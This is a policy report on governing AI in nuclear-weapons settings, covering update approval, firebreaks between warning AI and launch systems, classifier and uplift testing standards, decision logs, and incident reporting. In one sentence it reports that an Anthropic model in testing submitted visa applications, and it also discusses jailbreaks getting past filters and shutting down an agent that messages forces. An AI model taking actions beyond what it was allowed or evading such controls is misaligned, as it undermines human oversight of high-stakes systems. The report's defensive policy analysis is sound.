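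An updated model should not be approved on a better average score alone. Suppose the old version counts launchers correctly in 94% of test images and the new one in 96%. The new version may have corrected errors in 5% of the images and introduced errors in another 3%. Analysts who had learned where the old version went wrong would be unprepared for the new errors. Before approval, reviewers should therefore list every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and judge how much harm each error could do.

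The approval should also cover the instructions given to the model, the data it can search and its settings, since any of these can change its behaviour. In Touchent's experiment, the language of the prompt did so. A military could record a hash of the approved version and check before each shift that this version is running.

Reviewers will struggle to keep up with updates to commercial AI. If a supplier issues an update every six weeks and a single team needs ten weeks to approve each one, the military has to skip two updates in five. This is tolerable when the skipped updates only add features. When an update closes a security hole, the military can keep running a tool with a known flaw, install the update unchecked, or switch the tool off until the check is finished, which works only if the staff can manage without it.

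Militaries should plan to operate without AI, which requires trained people, working equipment and a rule about who can order the switch. If an AI tool for finding launchers examines 2,000 images a day and the remaining analysts can examine 300, they need to decide in advance which 300 matter most. They also need practice, so a military could turn off the AI during exercises without warning the staff and measure how long they take to produce a sound assessment.

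Switching off a tool does not remove its past mistakes. Its counts may already be in databases, briefings and the minds of the officers who read them. Shanahan warns that advanced models could cause "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The term presumably means that people come to see a situation only as the AI presents it. The fallback plan should therefore include marking or withdrawing everything the tool contributed, which is possible only if the military has kept a record of it.

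An enemy might also try to trigger the fallback. If a small cyberattack is enough to make a warning centre abandon its AI, an attacker could launch one just before striking to slow the staff's response. The fallback should work well enough that an enemy gains little by forcing it, and the exercises should confirm this.

### Firebreaks

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), a September editorial for the Arms Control Association, proposed that the major nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on building "automated 'firebreaks'" into their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks are one way to fix problems that a review finds. The editorial also called for independent audits and regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations.

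In the July speech, Kimball gave two examples of firebreaks: AI that supports early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and militaries should not use AI-assisted software to choose nuclear targets, either for war plans or during a war. Neither is automated in the usual sense, since the first is a physical separation and the second is a rule for planners. An automated firebreak might be a device that rejects any order without a code entered by hand, or software that shuts down an AI agent if it tries to send a message to the forces.

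In July, Kimball wanted barriers against escalation "without human approval". The September editorial omits those words, so taken literally it would block AI-enabled actions even if a person had approved them. The shorter version may just be a summary, but engineers would need to know whether the barriers should allow actions that a person has approved.

A machine can also block only what it can recognise, such as a command passing between two computers. It cannot easily determine whether flying a drone near a rival's missile base will lead to nuclear escalation, because that depends on how the rival reacts. Firebreaks are therefore better suited to blocking orders and connections than to limiting military operations in general.

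A more detailed list may come from a project by the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and promises specific policy options. The partners plan to assess these options for the United States in tabletop exercises, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The exercises should include people who have served in command posts, because a barrier that seems sensible in theory may be impossible to use in the ten minutes a president has to make a decision.

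*AI and Nuclear Command* (Darryl Scarborough, Arms Control Association, November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Firebreaks could be part of such an agreement. But states do not need to wait for one, since a barrier against a mistaken launch protects the state that builds it even if its rivals do nothing.

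### How a firebreak could fail

In Kimball's first example, a state runs its warning AI on separate computers whose only output is a screen in the warning centre. No cable connects them to the computers that send launch orders, so the AI cannot launch anything, even if it has a fault or a hacker takes it over.

One night the AI misclassifies an unusual flash as a probable missile. The officer on duty believes the screen and phones the commander, who raises the alert level as a precaution. Bombers take off and submarines leave port. The rival sees this and puts its own forces on alert. The AI also uses intelligence about the rival's readiness, so it now rates an attack as more likely. The commander sees the higher figure and raises the alert level again.

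The barrier has worked without fault, but the two states are closer to war. People relayed the error across the gap by phone, and the rival's reaction then seemed to confirm it. Extending the barrier to alert orders would not help much, because a person gave those orders. Showing the officers which of the rival's moves came after their own side's alert would help more, as would having someone outside the warning centre assess the evidence without those moves.

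The gap can also disappear if a contractor connects the two networks for an exercise and forgets to remove the cable, or if a later modernisation merges them to save money. A firebreak therefore needs regular inspection, preferably by people who did not help build it.

Even so, separating warning from launch is worth doing, because it is fairly cheap and rules out the worst failure.

### What the barriers cost

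Reviews and approvals slow modernisation, and the delay creates safety risks of its own. Old equipment can also fail, as it did in the American false alarm of 1980. Lin (2025) sees opportunities for AI to improve surety in areas such as planning and predictive maintenance. If approving a tool that detects worn parts takes two years, some of those parts may fail in the meantime.

The amount of review should therefore depend on what a wrong output could do. A maintenance tool needs only a light check if technicians inspect each part anyway. A tool that contributes to missile warning needs the full process, including a pass mark set in advance and a new approval for each update. Managers will be tempted to describe their tools as harmless to get the lighter check, so someone else should decide which review each tool gets.

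Secrecy makes fail-safe reviews harder because reviewers need high-level clearances, and few people with those clearances understand how modern models fail. Most experts on these failures are employed by AI companies, some of which sell models to the military and would have an interest in the findings. A government could clear more university researchers and bar reviewers from judging their own employers' products. It could also publish how many AI components reviewers found, what share had passed testing and how many findings remained unresolved. An enemy would learn little from these figures.

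Generals will worry most about a barrier that blocks a legitimate order. If an order has to pass through devices at five command posts, and each device wrongly rejects 1 valid order in 500, about 1% of valid orders would fail to get through. Backup routes reduce that figure if they use different equipment. But a nuclear attack might destroy command posts and kill officers, so a barrier that needs three people to confirm an order could block a valid one when only two are alive. Destruct devices carry a further risk, since an enemy who learned the signal could disarm a retaliatory strike in flight.

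Whether the danger is worth accepting depends partly on how long a state can wait. The US Navy resisted coded locks for decades because a submarine cut off from its commanders might never receive the code. It accepted them after the 1992 review, and the United States still considers its submarines a reliable deterrent. This is modest evidence that a barrier can become routine despite such fears, though it hasn't been tested in a war. Submarines are the easiest case, because they are hard to find and their crews can wait for a missing code. A state whose missiles sit in known silos a few minutes' flight from its enemy has less time both to correct a wrongly blocked order and to notice a false warning.

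## Technical standards: what exists and what is missing

A technical standard makes different organizations' reports about their safeguards comparable. Without one, two AI companies can both report that they filter nuclear requests, or two militaries that they review their AI tools, even if one does so far better than the other. A useful standard needs a defined quantity to measure, a test method, a pass mark, someone entitled to check, and a consequence for failing.

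Drink-driving laws have all five parts of a testing standard: a quantity to measure (alcohol in the breath), a method (a reading from an approved machine), a pass mark (the legal limit), someone who can demand a test (the police), and a consequence for failing (the driver can lose their licence). Anthropic's test of its nuclear classifier had no public pass mark and no stated consequence for failing.

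### Five existing instruments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, also published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons in the US military.

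| Instrument | Quantity | Test method | Pass mark | Who checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | The user's choice | The user's choice | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether certain management processes exist | An audit of records and practice | Every requirement met | A certification body that the company pays | No certificate |
| EU code of practice | Risk in four named areas | The company's choice, within the code's rules | "Acceptable" risk, as the company defines it | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
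| SB 53 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The company's choice | The company's choice | California's Attorney General | Civil penalties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement and reliable performance | Realistic tests and a senior review | The reviewers' opinion | Senior Pentagon officials | No approval for the weapon |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 clearly has all five, but it measures paperwork and procedure. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025, which is some evidence that it has a process for handling risks but doesn't show how often its nuclear classifier is wrong.

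SB 53 and the EU code are stronger because the body checking compliance has legal powers, but both let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU code requires providers to assess each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it and assess it again. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds and comply with them, so a developer can obey the law by meeting a lax threshold. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to address both, but the framework's upper risk tiers leave out nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy also has no nuclear threshold.

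SB 53's threshold is also incomplete because it specifies how severe an incident must be but not how likely. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident of that size. One company could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as material while another ignored it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, was narrower and covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That would be a poor test for nuclear weapons, because any single chatbot release is unlikely to lead to a bomb, but even a small chance matters.

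SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is sensible for textbook physics, but it is less clear how the exclusion applies when a model combines a hundred public papers into advice that none of them contains, as the journalist Howard Morland did by hand.

SB 53 lists nuclear weapons among those that a model might give "expert-level assistance" in creating. The EU code requires providers always to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIST's framework does not mention these threats, but its 2024 companion document on generative AI does. ISO/IEC 42001 and Directive 3000.09 have no separate rules for nuclear weapons.

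The coverage of military systems is worse. The AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Militaries can voluntarily adopt the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but neither sets a maximum error rate for warning tools. Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon but applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover a tool that interprets satellite data or drafts a president's briefing. The Pentagon's surety standards don't require checks on the warning behind a launch order either. An AI briefing could therefore lead a president to launch nuclear weapons by mistake, killing millions of people, without anyone breaching these rules.

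### Washington at the end of 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified government test of new models, but only for their hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing system.

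The order does not mention nuclear weapons. It assigns the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Department and several White House officials. The Department of Energy, which employs the weapons scientists, could join only under a general phrase about other agencies. The order is still a useful precedent because it includes a classified benchmark, an official who sets the threshold and a way to tell companies the results, which are most of what a nuclear test would need.

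On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the first layer as covering "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". This wording allows the controls to cover nuclear weapons but does not require it.

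The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim of the controls, which is to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

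The companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have standards to audit against. Each company will also write its own standards, so an auditor could pass a company with weak standards and fail a stricter one for a small breach. The accord has no penalty beyond embarrassment if an auditor finds something badly wrong. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and could add a nuclear one.

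The White House's AI task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to decide how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has asked the President's science advisers for a report on three areas. One is the security of computer systems and critical infrastructure, another is biosecurity along with other "dual-use" technology (which has both civilian and military uses), and the last is how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. The report could cover nuclear power plants as critical infrastructure and enrichment as a dual-use technology, but the request does not mention nuclear risk.

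Congress could go further than the task force or undo some existing rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill from June that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. If it overrode SB 53, which names nuclear weapons, without naming them itself, the country would have less protection than before.

### A nuclear test for every leading model

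The most important missing standard is a shared set of nuclear questions and practical tasks for testing every leading model before release, held by a body whose staff have security clearances. In the United States, this body should be the NNSA. President Biden's 2024 memorandum, archived in AGORA as *National Security Memorandum on AI*, directed the Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA, to build systematic tests for nuclear and radiological risk. But a president can drop such an assignment, and the 2026 order does not mention it.

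Tests should measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers solve 30% of the tasks using textbooks and a search engine, and that the agency would be worried if a model raised this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the testers would need about 350 attempts with the model and 350 without. At ten tasks each, this would take 70 engineers, and probably more, because one person's attempts are not independent of each other. The weapons laboratories could do this for a few models a year. For the rest, they could give the tasks to each model alone, which costs less but provides weaker evidence of what a person could do with it. A score of 10% on 50 tasks would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 200 tasks would cut this to about 4.

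The test set would stop being useful, perhaps sooner than its builders expected, as happened with the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network. The agency should therefore keep some harder tasks in reserve and retire any that leak. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons scientists, and each could keep its own secret set, run it on the same model and share only the score. If the American test found no dangerous capability and the French one found a lot, the Americans would know that their test was missing something without seeing the French questions.

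The agency could test models with public weights without anyone's permission, but testing after release would mostly serve to warn of risks. To prevent harm, the agency would have to persuade developers to submit the weights before release.

### A classifier test that allows a few errors

A company should also have to show that its nuclear filter rarely flags benign conversations. A reasonable minimum standard is a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence requires testing the filter on about 30,000 benign conversations without a single false positive.

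A test that allows no errors is hard on good classifiers, though. If a classifier's true rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than the standard requires, it still has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 conversations and failing. A longer test can allow a few errors and give the same confidence:

| False alarms allowed | Benign conversations needed | Chance that this classifier passes |
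|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 53% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 86% |

The company would have to choose a row before starting. Otherwise it could keep adding conversations until the figures happened to look good.

All 30,000 conversations should be about nuclear subjects, because even a poor classifier could correctly label unrelated ones. NNSA staff could not label that many, but university and hospital staff without clearances could collect most of them from coursework, clinical questions and discussions of the news. The NNSA could then check a sample.

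A classifier that never flagged anything would pass this test with a perfect score. The standard therefore needs a second part that tests the classifier on harmful prompts at the same settings. If it catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%. Determined users will write different prompts, so red teamers with clearances should attack it as well. A company that failed either part would have to fix the classifier before releasing a more capable model.

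### Passing secret findings to a company

After a classified test, the agency has to tell the company enough to act on without giving away secrets. The NNSA took about a year to do this for Anthropic. A standard form for sharing results, agreed in advance, should make the process quicker.

The form could have an unclassified page and a classified annex. The page would state the model version, the broad area in which the model gave help, a grade from 0 to 3, the agency's confidence in that grade, the safeguard the agency wants and a deadline. The annex would contain the evidence, which the few company employees with security clearances could read in a secure room. Companies without cleared employees or a secure room would need to arrange for them.

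Even the unclassified page should stay confidential, at least until the company has fixed the problem or withheld the model. If a page marked "grade 3, enrichment" leaked, a proliferator would know which model to steal.

Under SB 53, a company may redact its published safety documents to protect national security, but it must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible rule, and a nuclear standard could copy it, with the NNSA keeping any full version that contains Restricted Data. Outsiders would then at least know that a finding exists. If a company missed a deadline under the standard, the NNSA could inform the congressional committees with clearances. That consequence is mild, but it would not require a new licensing system.

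### What the officer saw, and when

States promise that people will control nuclear decisions, but the evidence needed to check this is usually missing. A standard record would include everything shown on an officer's screen during a warning, along with when it appeared, which sensor or report it came from, whether AI had interpreted it, and what the officer did next.

In a hypothetical exercise, an AI tool reports a probable launch at 02:10:05. At 02:12:30, a message appears in a side window saying that radar has found nothing. The officer confirms the warning at 02:12:40. A report of the exercise would give the officer's decision time as more than two and a half minutes, although the log would show that the officer had the radar message for only ten seconds.

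This makes human control measurable. A military might require that, in 95% of exercises, officers have at least 60 seconds with every contrary report before they have to decide. It could show this, again by the rule of three, with 60 consecutive exercises in which officers had that time. The Pentagon's inspector general already has staff with clearances who could check, and a warning centre that failed would have to change its displays or procedures before using the AI tool again. A real attack from nearby may not leave officers 60 seconds, and the state should know that before it relies on them as a safeguard.

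Each log entry could include a hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry would leave a trace. The log would still not prove that the officer read what was on the screen, and it would need the same protection as the warning centre.

### Incidents and updates

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. These deadlines are reasonable, but the definition does not suit nuclear risk. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a government stole a model to speed up a secret enrichment programme, it might be ten years before anyone was hurt, and until then the developer would not have to report the theft. The same is true if a user gets past a filter and obtains real help with a weapon. The EU code handles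 theft better because it asks providers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of weights, within five days.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the defence undersecretary Emil Michael will build a federal reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. The task force first acted after an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. If the reporting system covers jailbreaks that have not yet caused harm, it will fill much of the gap in SB 53.

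A nuclear version should list events that count even when nobody is hurt:

- Someone steals the weights of a model that gave significant help in the nuclear test.
- A user gets an answer that specialists with clearances judge useful for a weapon.
- A laboratory's model reveals secrets to a person who is not allowed to see them.
- A false alarm from an AI tool gets as far as an officer who has to act on it.

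Companies and militaries will be reluctant to report any of these, but aviation offers a partial answer. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A company that promptly reported a nuclear jailbreak could get similar treatment, but would face the full penalty if it hid one.

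The last gap is in the rules for updating a model in service. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but lets the developer decide what counts as substantial. A better rule would define which changes require retesting, with the full automated test after any change to the weights and a shorter one after a change to the instructions or tools. Testers would track new errors rather than the average score. A missile-warning tool, for example, might pass only if it made no new errors on a fixed list of false-attack cases. If the update failed, the military would go back to the old version.

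Urgent security fixes need an exception. The military could install them immediately under a temporary approval of, say, 14 days, if officers treat the tool's reports as unconfirmed until the test is finished.

### Who would write the standards

Standards bodies are slow. An ISO standard typically takes about three years because national committees comment on several drafts and vote. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU code, and they finished the safety chapter in about nine months, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The June order gave American agencies only 60 days to develop their classified benchmark, which is possible when few others have to agree.

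It would make sense to split the work on nuclear standards. NIST could lead an open group on the unclassified parts, such as the statistics, the forms, the log format and the definition of an incident. The group would have to include AI companies, nuclear operators, the militaries that use the tools, and universities and hospitals, whose staff and students would suffer most of the false alarms. The NNSA's laboratories would write the secret tasks and recommend what level of help should count as significant. Military commands should supply the facts about how a warning centre works, but should not set the pass mark for tools they want to buy.

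China and the United States both take part in the international committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, so a log format or an update rule set there could reach Chinese developers and perhaps the Chinese military without revealing anything about weapons. A test set could not be shared through the committee because it might reveal such information.

Writing a standard does not give anyone the authority to enforce it. The NNSA cannot make a company submit a model, and only Congress could give it that power. The Pentagon does not need Congress to write the logging and update rules into its contracts, and a supplier that refused them would lose the sale.

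### Secrecy, speed and box-ticking

The government's existing test for hacking ability shows the problems secrecy can cause. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will cross the NSA's threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. It adds that foreign developers may not want to give their models to an American intelligence agency. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework, because Congress was trying to legislate on the same subject without having seen it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

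When the government tests an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the questions and answers have to stay secret, but the number of tasks, the scoring method, the pass mark and usually the final result do not. A column in Semafor compares secret testing to approving medicines by a secret method, though it also suggests that the government has little to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That may be true of safety in general, but it is less true of nuclear weapons, where the government has known for eighty years which problems are hard.

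The speed of AI progress is only a weak objection to standards that specify a result, as Saltini and Pan's launch limit would. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 means the same thing whatever classifier a company uses next year. The nuclear tasks would need replacing more often, perhaps every few months. That is a drawback, and it requires permanent staff rather than a temporary committee.

The best-supported objection to new standards is that they encourage box-ticking. A company can hold an ISO certificate, publish a framework under SB 53 and hire an auditor under the accord, and still release a model that nobody has tested for nuclear uplift. New standards could easily add paperwork without changing this. Companies would also learn to do well on whatever the test measures, and an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be less thorough. These problems would be smaller if the government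 chose the auditor, selected the test conversations itself and told the company about the test only afterwards. Having fewer standards would help more. If an agency had the staff for only one, the nuclear test set should come first, because good record-keeping would not reveal that a model can solve enrichment problems.
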